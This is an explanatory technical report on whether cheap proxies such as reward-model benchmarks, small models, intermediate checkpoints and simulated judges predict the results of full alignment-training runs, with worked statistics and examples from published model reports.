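# When cheap proxy signals predict the outcome of full alignment training runs

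## Alignment training, cheap proxies and how a prediction is scored

Alignment training follows a language model's pretraining and shapes its behaviour, including whether it answers helpfully, indicates when it lacks the information to answer and refuses dangerous requests. Many researchers call it post-training. Pretraining alone does not produce these habits because it only trains a model to continue text, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

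A team doing alignment training must choose a recipe, meaning a complete combination of data, algorithm and settings such as the learning rate. The sure way to find the best of twenty recipes is to train a full-size model to the end with each one and compare the results. These full runs are called target runs. Few teams can afford all of them, so teams use proxies, which are cheaper measurements that they hope will rank the recipes in the same order as the target runs would.

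*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports the hours of graphics processor time (GPU-hours) used in each stage of training Olmo 3, a family of open models with 7 and 32 billion parameters from the Allen Institute for AI. One stage, direct preference optimisation, took 1,947 GPU-hours in the final runs and 65,322 in earlier experiments and failed attempts. Such development work used more than 91% of the GPU-hours in every stage of Olmo 3's alignment training.

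### The stages of alignment training

*Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) describes the typical training order for models that reason at length as supervised fine-tuning, then an optional round of preference training, then reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example responses. SFT uses the same computation as pretraining, but on a small curated set of prompts and answers. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* that SFT gives every token of every example the same weight. The algorithm doesn't distinguish good examples from poor ones, so whoever selects the data must do so beforehand.

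Preference training starts from comparisons. People, or another model standing in for them, look at two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the team first uses these comparisons to fit a reward model, a model that gives any response a number standing for how much people would prefer it. The link between the numbers and the comparisons is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If r(x, y) is the reward for response y to prompt x, then

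P(y₁ beats y₂) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)]

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A response whose reward is one point higher than the other's has a 73% chance, and one whose reward is two points higher has an 88% chance. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the choices people made as probable as possible.

This formula depends only on the difference between the two responses' rewards. Adding ten points to every response for one prompt doesn't change any prediction, so a single reward means little by itself, and rewards for different prompts can't be safely compared. Reward models are usually tested on accuracy, which is the share of new comparisons in which the better response gets the higher reward. The size of the gap between the two rewards doesn't affect accuracy.

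The simplest use of a reward model involves no training at all. In best-of-N sampling, a team draws N responses from the language model and keeps the one with the highest reward. RLHF goes further and changes the language model itself, which in this setting goes by the name of policy: a distribution over responses to a prompt. The policy produces responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm, most often proximal policy optimisation (PPO), makes high-scoring responses more likely, in steps that it keeps deliberately small. The quantity to maximise is

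average reward − β × KL(policy, reference)

where the KL divergence measures how far the policy has drifted from a frozen reference, normally the model as it stood after SFT, and β sets the price of drifting. The penalty is there because the reward model only approximates what people want. A policy that trains too hard against it ends up with responses that score well and are bad, which researchers call overoptimisation.

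Direct preference optimisation (DPO) gets rid of the loop. The best policy for the objective above has a known mathematical form, and solving that form for the reward gives β × log(policy probability / reference probability), plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. That term cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula, because only differences count there. A team can therefore train the policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, with no separate reward model and no sampling along the way. (A reward model may still choose the pairs beforehand.)

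Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains models on mathematics and code by checking whether an answer is correct or a program passes its tests. For these tasks, such checks are a better signal than preferences. A common RLVR algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples a group of responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If all the responses are right, or all are wrong, their scores are equal and GRPO has no better responses to reinforce. The success of training therefore depends heavily on whether the model can sometimes solve the training problems when RLVR begins.

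Teams vary the order of the stages and drop some. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter model that went from a heavy SFT stage straight to 200 steps of RLVR, with no preference training in between. The stages also differ widely in how much compute they use. For the 32-billion-parameter reasoning version of Olmo 3, Morrison and colleagues report about 18,000 GPU-hours for SFT (two runs at different learning rates, which the team then merged), 661 for DPO and 95,900 for RLVR. Most of the RLVR compute went to generating responses, which averaged over 10,000 tokens each.

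### Five families of proxy

**Tests of the reward model.** Before spending anything on RLHF, a team can check how well its reward model separates good responses from bad ones. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built a test of 1,865 prompts, most of them with one right response and three wrong ones. The reward model has to score a little over 7,000 responses, plus a small category with longer lists of answers. They also ran the full alternative for 17 reward models, using PPO to train a policy with each one and measuring how good the policy became. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) trained policies with DPO instead. Each reward model had to score 128,000 responses before training began, and the trained models then spent six days on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two anonymous models. The expense limited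 this experiment to nine reward models.

A team can compare datasets by scoring their training examples, perhaps with a reward model, and choosing the dataset with the higher scores. Frick and colleagues used such scores to select individual examples. For each of 8,000 prompts, the reward model scored 16 responses, and the top one became the preferred response for DPO. *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) gives a rule of thumb that training on a token takes about three times as much compute as a forward pass on it. One scoring pass by a model of equal size therefore takes about a third of the compute of one training pass. The SFT stage in *Dory1.0-4B* made nine passes over its data, so scoring that data once would have taken about 4% of the stage's compute, and less with a smaller scorer.

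One proxy is the **score of an intermediate checkpoint**, a saved copy of the model partway through its training. A team that plans SFT followed by RLVR can test each candidate model after SFT and run RLVR only on the best one. The test can measure accuracy or pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) reports that RLVR took 1,697 GPU-hours and all the earlier stages together took 327, so stopping before RLVR would have used 16% of the total. The Olmo 3 figures above give almost the same share for stopping after SFT.

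The best-documented case of using a smaller model as a proxy comes from pretraining. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) pretrained models of 14 sizes on 25 different text collections to test whether the small models' results ranked the collections in the same order as the largest models' results. The largest models had a billion parameters, and a typical proxy had 150 million. Every model was trained on 100 tokens per parameter, so a 150-million-parameter model saw 15% as much text as the largest and used about 2% of the compute. Training on all 25 collections at that size takes little more than half the compute of one run at the largest size.

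**The first part of a run** can serve as a proxy for the whole run. A team starts the full-size run and stops it early. One of the RLVR runs in *CantoneseLLM v2* took 300 steps and 1,223 GPU-hours. If the team had checked at step 75 and abandoned a poor recipe, it would have used about 300 GPU-hours, assuming that all steps take roughly the same compute. This proxy usually takes the most compute of those listed, and it also resembles the target run most closely.

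### Measures of agreement

Suppose a team has a proxy score and a final score for each of several recipes, and plots one against the other. Pearson's correlation, r, measures how closely the points lie to a straight line, from −1 (a perfect falling line) to 1 (a perfect rising line). One extreme recipe can dominate r. If one recipe's run collapses and scores very badly on both measures, r may be high even though the proxy ranks the other recipes at random.

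Spearman's correlation is Pearson's applied to ranks, which tames such outliers. If no two recipes tie, and d is the difference between a recipe's two ranks, it equals

1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / [n(n² − 1)]

for n recipes. When this report gives a rank correlation, it means Spearman's.

R-squared is the share of the variation in final scores that the proxy accounts for. With a straight line fitted to one proxy, it is the square of the correlation, so a correlation of 0.70 gives an R-squared of 0.49. Some papers compute R-squared directly between predicted and actual scores, without fitting a line first. A method that predicts every score ten points too high does badly on that version, even though it ranks the scores perfectly.

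A team that only wants to pick a recipe doesn't care about such an offset. Magnusson and colleagues therefore separate the error in predicted scores from what they call decision accuracy, the share of all recipe pairs that the proxy puts in the same order as the target runs do. Guessing gives 50%. When there are no ties, decision accuracy equals (τ + 1)/2, where τ is Kendall's rank correlation.

Regret, the most direct measure, is the final score of the best candidate minus the final score of the candidate the proxy picked.

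These measures can disagree badly. Suppose one proxy ranks five recipes A, B, C, D, E, and a second ranks them B, C, E, A, D.

| Recipe | Final score | Final rank | Rank by first proxy | Rank by second proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 57 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 62 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 61 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| D | 55 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| E | 50 | 5 | 5 | 3 |

For the first proxy, the rank differences are 2, 1, 1, 0 and 0. Their squares add up to 6, so Spearman's correlation is 1 − 36/120 = 0.70. The proxy puts only two of the ten pairs, A–B and A–C, in the wrong order, so its decision accuracy is 80%. Most papers would report these as respectable numbers. But a team that trusts this proxy trains A, which scores 57, while the best recipe scores 62, so its regret is 5 points. The average of the five final scores is also 57, so the team would have done as well on average by picking a recipe at random.

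The second proxy has the same Spearman correlation (0.70) and decision accuracy (80%). Its regret is zero because it misorders only the weaker recipes and still ranks the best one first. Correlation and decision accuracy average over the whole list, but the result for a team that picks one recipe depends only on which recipe the proxy ranks first.

B and C are also hard to rank because they lie only one point apart and the final scores are noisy. Two runs of the same recipe with different random seeds (the starting values and the order of the data) end with different scores. In pretraining, Magnusson and colleagues found standard deviations between such runs of up to 2 percentage points for some recipes. With that much noise, a recipe that is truly one point better loses a comparison of single runs more than a third of the time. Even if each recipe's score is averaged over three runs, as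 in their final ranking, the worse recipe would win about 27% of the time. A proxy can't reliably predict the order of two recipes when repeating the full runs could reverse it this often.

### Why a correlation from few runs is weak evidence

Target runs are expensive, so studies that check a proxy against them tend to have few. The standard way to see what this costs is a confidence interval that goes back to the statistician Ronald Fisher. For a correlation r from n runs, the 95% interval is

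tanh( artanh(r) ± 1.96 / √(n − 3) )

A correlation cannot exceed 1, so its sampling error is skewed when r is high. Applying artanh to r makes the error roughly normal, with a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 3) whatever the true correlation is. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard deviations either side of artanh(r), and tanh converts its ends back to correlations. With r = 0.70 and nine runs, artanh(r) is 0.867 and the margin is 1.96/√6 = 0.800. The ends are 0.067 and 1.667, which convert back to 0.07 and 0.93. A correlation of 0.70 across nine runs is therefore compatible with anything from a nearly useless proxy to an excellent one.

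Fisher's formula assumes Pearson's correlation and normally distributed data. *An introduction to new robust linear and monotonic correlation coefficients* (Tabatabai, Bailey and colleagues, 2021) uses a slightly larger variance, (1 + r²/2)/(n − 3), for rank-based and other robust correlations. The table shows both intervals for a hypothetical correlation of 0.70, at the sample sizes of some experiments mentioned earlier.

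| Number of points | An experiment of that size | Fisher interval | Wider interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | The five recipes above | −0.48 to 0.98 | −0.59 to 0.98 |
| 9 | DPO runs by Frick and colleagues | 0.07 to 0.93 | −0.03 to 0.94 |
| 17 | PPO runs by Malik and colleagues | 0.33 to 0.88 | 0.28 to 0.90 |
| 25 | Text collections in *DataDecide* (pretraining) | 0.42 to 0.86 | 0.38 to 0.87 |
| 113 | Reward models that Malik and colleagues tried in best-of-N sampling | 0.59 to 0.78 | 0.58 to 0.79 |

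The last row is much better because best-of-N needs no training, but for the same reason it is weaker evidence about training. The approximation is unreliable for the first proxy, which has only five points, but we can count the possible orders directly. Five recipes have 120 possible orders, and 14 of them give a Spearman correlation of 0.70 or more, so a proxy that is pure noise would do at least as well as the first proxy about 12% of the time.

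Even these intervals are probably too narrow. They assume independent points, but the recipes in one study often share a base model or most of their data, and near-copies add less information than the same number of independent recipes would. They also assume that the researchers looked at only one correlation. Frick and colleagues computed 12 metrics over 12 domains, and the best of many correlations on the same nine runs will look strong partly by chance.

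### Why correlation falls when every candidate is good

A low correlation can also mislead. Researchers who study entrance exams have long faced this problem, because they can compare test scores with later success only for the applicants who got in. In *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test*, Zimmermann, Klusmann and Hampe (2017) simulated 1,000 applicants for whom the test correlated 0.57 with later success. They admitted the top fifth by the sum of test score and school grades. Among those admitted, the correlation was 0.37. A little of the drop occurred because the sum let some applicants offset weak tests with strong grades; without that effect, the correlation was 0.40. The rest came from range restriction. The test was as good as before, but the admitted applicants differed less from one another, while the luck and other influences that the test missed were as large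 as ever.

The same happens with recipes, because an experienced team's shortlist usually contains only sensible ones. In the five-recipe example, if the team had already discarded D and E, the first proxy's Spearman correlation on the remaining three would be −0.50 instead of 0.70. Frick and colleagues chose nine popular reward models that scored high on an older benchmark, reasoning that these would be the hardest to tell apart. This makes the test stringent, but a weak correlation among the nine is little evidence of how well the same measure would rank models that vary more in quality.

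A correction exists. Pfaffel, Kollmayer and colleagues (2016), in *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions*, give the version by the psychologist Thorndike for the simple case in which the proxy itself did the selecting:

corrected r = r(S/s) / √(1 + r²(S²/s² − 1))

Here s is the standard deviation of the proxy among the selected candidates and S is its standard deviation among all of them. The team knows both, since the proxy takes little enough compute to run on every candidate. If the correlation on the shortlist is 0.55, and the shortlist's proxy scores spread half as widely as the full set's, the corrected correlation is 0.80. The formula requires a straight-line relation with equal scatter along its whole length, which may well not hold because training runs sometimes collapse.

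Whether to correct the correlation depends on the decision. A team cutting fifty rough ideas down to five should use the correlation over the full range, but a team choosing among the last five should use the lower, uncorrected figure. Studies that widen the range call for the same caution. To test how reward models cope with wrong labels, Malik and colleagues flipped preferences in a training set that GPT-4o had judged, and used the resulting low-performing models as a control. Almost any test will separate such a model from a sound one, so including it raises the correlation without making it any easier to choose between two sound models.

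## The case for choosing recipes with cheap proxies

Advocates of proxies point out that a team picking a recipe only needs to rank the candidates correctly. They add that the realistic alternative is to train two or three recipes in full and ignore the rest. Frick and colleagues call full RLHF runs "prohibitively expensive" as a test of reward models. They also complain about the wait, since a developer who must finish a full run to evaluate each reward model can't try many.

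### Why the order is enough

Suppose that recipe i would end with true quality Qᵢ after a full run, and that its proxy score is

Pᵢ = a × Qᵢ + c + eᵢ

where a is a positive number, c is an error common to all the recipes and eᵢ is an error peculiar to recipe i. The difference between two proxy scores is then

P₁ − P₂ = a × (Q₁ − Q₂) + (e₁ − e₂)

and c has dropped out. It may come from a small model that scores 20 points low with every recipe, or from a judge that is too generous to every response. A small value of a squeezes the differences together, which makes them harder to see, but it can't reverse them. Only the individual errors can.

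*Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) expresses this requirement for pretraining data as an equality of signs, meaning that if dataset A beats dataset B on the small model, A must also beat B on the large model once a team has tuned the large model's settings for each dataset. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) takes the same view of the pretraining experiments for Soofi S, a German–English model with 30 billion parameters. The developers trained a proxy model, based on a 1.7-billion-parameter design, on about 100 billion tokens of each candidate mixture. They used the results to select a family of data and expressly did not try to predict the final model's performance. They kept the English data fixed and varied only the German or multilingual part, so that most sources of error would be common to all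 the candidates.

Teams use a similar method in midtraining, a late part of pretraining that uses smaller, better datasets. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes testing a new dataset by training a model on 5 billion tokens of it mixed with 5 billion tokens of web text. The developers compared the result with a model trained on 10 billion tokens of web text alone, to control for the benefit of training for longer. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar test with smaller models and shorter runs, where half the data came from the previous large run's mixture and half from the new source.

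However, candidates given the same settings may still have different errors. *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes an open alignment-training recipe for Meta's Llama 3.1 models, includes a small DPO experiment on the 70-billion-parameter model. The table shows the average benchmark scores for two preference mixtures at two learning rates.

| Learning rate | Earlier mixture | Mixture finally chosen |
|---|---|---|
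| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 72.74 | 71.14 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 71.17 | 74.35 |

A team that compared the mixtures only at the higher learning rate would have picked the wrong one. Each score comes from a single run, and changing only the random seed moved the 70-billion-parameter SFT model's score between 70.0 and 72.6, so the 1.6-point gap in the first row could be chance. The 3.2-point gap in the second row is harder to attribute to chance.

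### An early test with simulated judges

*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested the argument on alignment training itself. Its proxy kept the model and the length of training but replaced human annotators with language models, at about $6 per 1,000 comparisons instead of $300. The researchers tuned each training method on simulated preferences and scored the resulting model with simulated judges. They then trained methods on human preferences and asked people to judge those models. The score was a win rate, the share of prompts on which the judge preferred the model's response to one from Davinci003, an OpenAI model of the time.

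The reported Spearman correlation between simulated and human win rates was 0.98 over eleven systems. That figure overstates the agreement because it includes finished models such as GPT-4 and ChatGPT. For these models, the simulated and human evaluations differed only in who judged the outputs, and the models were so unequal that most judges would have ranked them correctly. Among only the systems trained for the study, the correlation was 0.94. The results give both win rates for six remaining systems.

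| System | Simulated win rate (%) | Human win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 46.8 | 55.1 |
| Best-of-1024 | 45.0 | 50.7 |
| Expert iteration (SFT on best-of-N responses) | 41.9 | 45.7 |
| SFT on 52,000 examples | 39.2 | 40.7 |
| SFT on 10,000 examples | 36.7 | 44.3 |
| Further SFT on preferred responses | 36.6 | 37.9 |

The simulated win rates are too low for all six systems, by 4.7 points on average, but they put the systems in the right order except for the two SFT models, which used no preference feedback. The four methods that learned from feedback came out in the same order in both rankings, which had a 1 in 24 chance of happening at random. This is respectable evidence for the advocates' argument, but it comes from very few methods, all starting from one 7-billion-parameter model and judged on simple single-turn requests. The standard errors are close to 2 points, as large as some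 of the gaps between systems.

A single GPT-4 judge agreed with the majority of human annotators about as often as another human did (65% against 66%). Yet when the team used this judge alone, the simulation showed no overoptimisation, and best-of-1024 looked much better than PPO, which the human data contradicted. Dubois and colleagues suspected that the GPT-4 judge was too consistent. People disagree with one another and with themselves, and this noise produces a worse reward model that is easier to exploit. The final simulator therefore used 13 simulated annotators and flipped a quarter of the training preferences at random. These annotators agreed less well with people on single comparisons, but the simulator better predicted how the training methods would behave.

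The simulated preferences were much worse as a replacement for the real run. In human evaluation, the PPO model trained in the simulator won 43% of the time, no better than the SFT model it started from (44%). PPO trained on human preferences won 55%. The simulator helped the team choose a method, but they still had to train with it on human data.

Later results on such judges are mixed. *Tulu 3* used five different language models to label the same 10,000 prompts and trained a DPO model on each set of labels. The models' average scores ranged only from 56.6 to 57.3, so the choice of judge hardly mattered. But judges can agree because they share a bias. The *Olmo 3* team found that its GPT judge tended to prefer longer responses, and in its chat data it kept only pairs whose responses differed in length by at most 100 tokens. Dubois and colleagues had seen the same preference in both their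 simulated annotators and their crowdworkers, so part of the agreement between the two may have come from a shared preference for length.

Frick and colleagues tested judges on tasks with a right answer in mathematics, science, code, general knowledge and instruction following. Each judge chose between a correct and an incorrect response from the same model. Average accuracy ranged from 56% to 68%, where guessing gives 50%. Claude 3.5 scored 68% with one prompt and 59% with another, and even with the better prompt it scored only 54% on code. These accuracies are consistent with the AlpacaFarm result, since many weak judgments can add up to a good ranking of models, but they show that a simulated judge needs checking again for each new kind of task.

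### What a proxy is worth

How good must the order be? A simple model gives an answer. Measure the final quality of a team's candidate recipes in standard deviations from their average, do the same with the proxy scores, and assume that the two are jointly normal with correlation r. A recipe with proxy score P then has an expected quality of r × P. If a team tests n recipes and picks the one with the highest proxy score, that score will on average be mₙ, the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. The expected quality of the chosen recipe is therefore

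r × mₙ

For ten recipes, m₁₀ is 1.54, so a team that chooses with a proxy of r = 0.7 can expect a recipe 1.08 standard deviations above the average. This takes ten proxy tests and one full run. A team with no proxy that trains k recipes in full and keeps the best can expect mₖ, which is 0.56 for two runs, 0.85 for three and 1.16 for five. Using the proxy with one full run is therefore better than three full runs and almost as good as five. If final scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, the team using the proxy has an expected gain of 2.2 points over a random pick and an expected regret of 0.9 points.

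With r = 0.3, the same ten tests yield 0.46, less than two full runs. With ten recipes, a proxy needs a correlation of 0.37 to match two full runs, 0.55 to match three and 0.76 to match five. Testing more recipes raises the yield slowly, because mₙ is only 1.87 for twenty recipes and 2.51 for a hundred. A proxy with r = 0.3 would need 21 recipes to match two full runs. At r = 0.7, testing a hundred recipes instead of ten would raise the yield from 1.08 to 1.76, if the straight-line relation still holds for the most extreme proxy scores. Overoptimisation is one reason it may not.

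*Tulu 3* reports that one DPO run took 80 GPU-hours on the 8-billion-parameter model and 1,216 on the 70-billion-parameter model. Trying ten mixtures on the small model and then training the large one on the winner would take 2,016 GPU-hours, while trying two mixtures on the large model would take 2,432. Assuming that small and large results correlate at 0.7, the first plan would have nearly twice the expected gain (1.08 standard deviations against 0.56). The case for using the small model as a proxy depends on that assumed correlation.

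Other proxies use more compute. If SFT takes 16% of the compute of a complete run, a team that trains ten candidates through SFT and continues with only the best uses as much compute as 2.4 complete runs. Evaluation adds to this total. It took between 10% and 20% of the Olmo 3 developers' compute while they worked out their recipe on 7-billion-parameter models.

The comparison so far favors full runs because it assumes that one run reveals a recipe's true quality. If noise between seeds is half as large as the real spread between recipes, the result of a full run correlates with true quality at 0.89, and the expected gain from three full runs falls from 0.85 to 0.76. A proxy that correlates at 0.7 with these noisy results would correlate at 0.78 with true quality. Scores can also vary less between seeds in small runs. In *Tulu 3*, five seeds of the 8-billion-parameter SFT model scored between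 59.8 and 60.1, while three seeds of the large model spanned 2.6 points. Small runs also take less compute to repeat, but repetition doesn't help if the small model consistently scores higher with the wrong recipe.

### How developers choose

Developers' own reports show proxies at nearly every stage of alignment training, usually mixed with a good deal of judgment.

To build its SFT data, *Tulu 3* first identified the skills in which its previous mixture lagged behind other models. It trained separate models for individual skills, ignoring all other tests, to estimate how high each score could go. It then combined the best specialised mixtures and added, removed and shrank datasets over several rounds, checking the major versions on the 8-billion-parameter model.

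For preference data, the team ran most of its experiments on the small model and used a variant of DPO throughout, partly because PPO was slower and more complex. It chose the algorithm and its settings using an early SFT checkpoint. The report includes fourteen of the mixture experiments, whose average scores range from 60.54 to 62.27, a spread of only 1.7 points. The final mixtures differ between the two model sizes. The 8-billion-parameter model's mixture includes about 20,000 synthetic instruction-following pairs that the 70-billion-parameter model's leaves out, while the larger model's mixture has about 83,000 pairs based on real user prompts that the smaller one's lacks.

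*Olmo 3* used a different proxy at each stage. To choose the SFT data for its reasoning model, the team started with a base of 100,000 examples, added up to 100,000 from one category at a time, and trained a checkpoint from the previous generation, OLMo 2, on each mixture. Each test used less than a tenth as many examples as the final dataset, which had about 2.3 million. The base mixture's average score was 39.2. Adding a set of verified reasoning examples raised it to 47.3, and replacing the base's code data with another collection lowered it to 34.5. The team still kept part of every dataset it had tested, including that code collection, because nearly all of them helped on at least one benchmark. Ranking the datasets only by average score would have lost some of this information about what each was good for.

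Preference training on long chains of reasoning takes much more compute than on short answers. The Olmo 3 team therefore compared prompt mixtures on the version of the model that answers directly, took the three best, regenerated the responses with reasoning switched on, and chose among those three by experiment. For the direct-answer version, the team also compared nine mixtures designed by hand after tests of single domains. Those tests had produced results that a developer would not have expected from the mixtures' contents alone, such as worse code scores after the team added more code prompts.

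Reinforcement learning took too much compute for the team to test every dataset and algorithm. Instead, the team started from an intermediate SFT checkpoint, trained on one dataset at a time, and watched the benchmarks over the first 500 to 1,000 steps. It tested new algorithms only on mathematics and occasionally ran the complete mixture to check that training stayed stable. Because compute and time were short, the team then trained the 32-billion-parameter model on the mixture developed for the 7-billion-parameter one. The final model was good, but the team tried no other mixture at the larger size, so we cannot tell whether another would have worked better.

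*NebulaExp-8B* (2026) compares three methods of choosing SFT data, one of which uses a proxy to set the proportions of the mixture. The proxy is how much each domain's data improves the average benchmark score, and each domain's share of the mixture is proportional to that gain. The other two methods aim for variety, one by counting clusters of similar examples and the other by removing near-duplicates. The gain-based mixture, with 150,000 examples, had the highest average score, 60.99, which was 5.98 points above the baseline, so it became the final SFT recipe.

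These reports show that proxies are standard practice, but not that they work. Developers seldom do full training runs on recipes they rejected because of proxy results, so they seldom find out whether one would have done better.

### Shortlisting and calibration

*Thomson* (2026), a report on the continued training of frontier models for "sovereign AI", describes a search for the best mixture of DPO data that began on a smaller proxy model. When the developers moved the winning mixture to the target model, it was no longer the best and would have done worse than the mixture they had selected by hand. They continued the search on the target model and found a better mixture. They write that this procedure saves compute "without treating proxy performance as a scale invariant ranking".

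The safeguard is therefore to use the proxy to make a shortlist and full runs to choose the winner. Olmo 3 did this with its three reasoning mixtures and in midtraining, where promising datasets from the 10-billion-token tests went into trial runs of the full 100 billion tokens. The team also carried two DPO models through reinforcement learning. One had the best average score, and the other scored slightly lower but gave better answers when staff tested it by hand.

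The table applies the model above to show how much a shortlist adds when a team starts with ten recipes. It gives the expected quality of the final choice, in standard deviations above the average recipe. The entries for shortlists of two and three are approximate.

| Full runs | No proxy | Shortlist by proxy with r = 0.3 | Shortlist by proxy with r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.46 | 1.08 |
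| 2 | 0.56 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.1 | 1.4 |

A proxy with a correlation of 0.3 is a poor way to pick the winner alone, but when it is used to choose which three of ten recipes to train in full, the best of those three is expected to be nearly as good as the best of five chosen at random. With a correlation of 0.7, the best of three is about as good as the best of eight. Training all ten would give the highest expected result, 1.54 standard deviations above the average recipe. Shortlisting is probably the advocates' strongest argument, because it helps even with proxies that nobody would trust to make the final decision.

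Full runs also give the team a chance to calibrate the proxy, that is, to fit it to real outcomes. In the simplest version, the team draws a straight line through the results,

predicted final score = intercept + slope × proxy score

and uses it to decide whether any untested recipe deserves a full run. The distances from the line can be informative too. If the recipes that produce long answers all finish below it, the proxy is probably rewarding length, and the team can lower its predictions for similar recipes.

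Calibrating the proxy and selecting a recipe call for different full runs, though. The best three of ten recipes have similar proxy scores, so training only those gives a poor estimate of the slope. With r = 0.7, the true slope is 0.7 in standard deviations, and an estimate from the top three would have a standard error of about 1.1, too large to show even whether the slope is positive. If the team trained the best, a middling and the worst recipe instead, the standard error would fall to about 0.33, but two of its three full runs would go to recipes it never expected to use. Full runs from earlier rounds of development can supply some of the needed spread in proxy scores without further training, as long as the proxy and the target run haven't changed much since.

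## The case for trusting only full training runs

Sceptics reject two assumptions behind the case for proxies. The first is that a proxy's errors stay about the same from the cheap test to the finished model. They argue that training changes the responses on which the team measured the proxy. The second is that the errors are about the same for the best recipe as for the average one. They argue that picking the top score favours recipes whose scores are too high. They add that finished runs of the same recipe differ from one another, so a team must repeat full runs anyway to learn how good its proxy is.

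### Training changes the responses

A team fits a reward model to one model's responses, then uses it to train a policy whose responses become less and less like the original ones. Sceptics conclude that a test on the original responses can't predict how the run will end. Their classic evidence is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which measured how true quality changes as a policy trains harder against an imperfect reward model.

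Human judgments would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its "gold" score as the truth. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. The researchers fitted smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to 90,000 of these labels. They then optimised a policy against each smaller model and tracked the policy's gold score.

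They expressed the amount of optimisation as a KL divergence. For a trained policy P and a starting policy Q,

KL = sum over all responses x of P(x) × log[P(x) / Q(x)]

This is zero when the two policies are identical. A policy that always gives one response, which the starting policy gave 1% of the time, has a KL of log 100, or 4.6. For best-of-N sampling the KL is log N − (N − 1)/N, so taking the best of 100 responses gives 3.6. With d as the square root of the KL, Gao and colleagues found that the gold reward followed

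best-of-N: d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × log d)

where a and b depend on the reward model. The reward rises while d is small, and then the b term pulls it down. For best-of-N, the peak comes at d = a/2b and its height is a²/4b.

The table applies the best-of-N formula to two hypothetical reward models. Model A has a = 1 and b = 0.25, and model B has a = 0.9 and b = 0.15. The rewards are in standard deviations of the gold score, measured from the starting policy's average.

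| N | KL | d | True reward with A | True reward with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 | 1.30 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 | 1.35 |

Model A peaks at N = 147 and model B at about N = 22,000. A team that compared them at N = 2 would choose A, but at N = 1,000 A would be 0.35 standard deviations worse than B.

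Early tests are even less informative under the formula for reinforcement learning. In the fits, a was nearly the same for reward models of every size, and only b differed. At d = 1 the logarithm is zero, so the true reward equals a whatever b is, and a measurement at that point can't distinguish the reward models. Suppose two of them share a = 1 but have b = 0.5 and b = 0.4. With the first, the true reward peaks at 1.36, at a KL of 7.4. With the second, it peaks at 1.79, at a KL of 20, by which point the true reward with the first has fallen to 1.12. (The formula has an infinite slope at zero, so it can't be right very close to the start.) In a similar synthetic setting, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, found that a reward model's test accuracy predicted the results of best-of-N better than those of PPO.

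One prompt in the 2022 experiment was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With N = 10, the small reward model selected "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With N = 100, it selected an answer about a tornado, which it scored far higher than the sponge but which had a gold score of −0.34. With N = 30,000, it selected an answer about a pothole, which had a slightly higher gold score than the sponge. The curves are averages over many prompts, so a single prompt can depart from them, and the gold model's scores are also imperfect.

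Later work has confirmed the rise and fall more firmly than the exact formulas. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning formula to DPO and related methods, using GPT-4 win rates as the ground truth. The formula fitted well, but so did a quadratic in d, which Gao and colleagues had used only for best-of-N. *RePO* (2025) reports a similar rise and fall for another preference method on 8 and 9 billion parameter models. Checkable rewards don't remove the problem either. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a book about reinforcement learning on one or a few GPUs, mentions a run whose reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

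The main revision concerns how far a team can safely go. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, show that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of preference comparisons behind the reward model and K is the KL the team allows. Beyond a K of about log M, further optimisation has nothing left to work with. Ten times as much data therefore supports only about 2.3 more units of KL. If the gain were simply proportional to √log M, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by 40%. The researchers tested this range with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, and the formula accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in peak reward when the labels had no noise. For the smallest reward model, plain log M fitted almost as well (99.0% against 99.2%). They used best-of-N and a reweighting of sampled responses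 that approximates reinforcement learning, and did not train policies. If the result carries over to training, two recipes with preference datasets of different sizes will peak at different points, and a comparison at one fixed KL may favour the wrong one.

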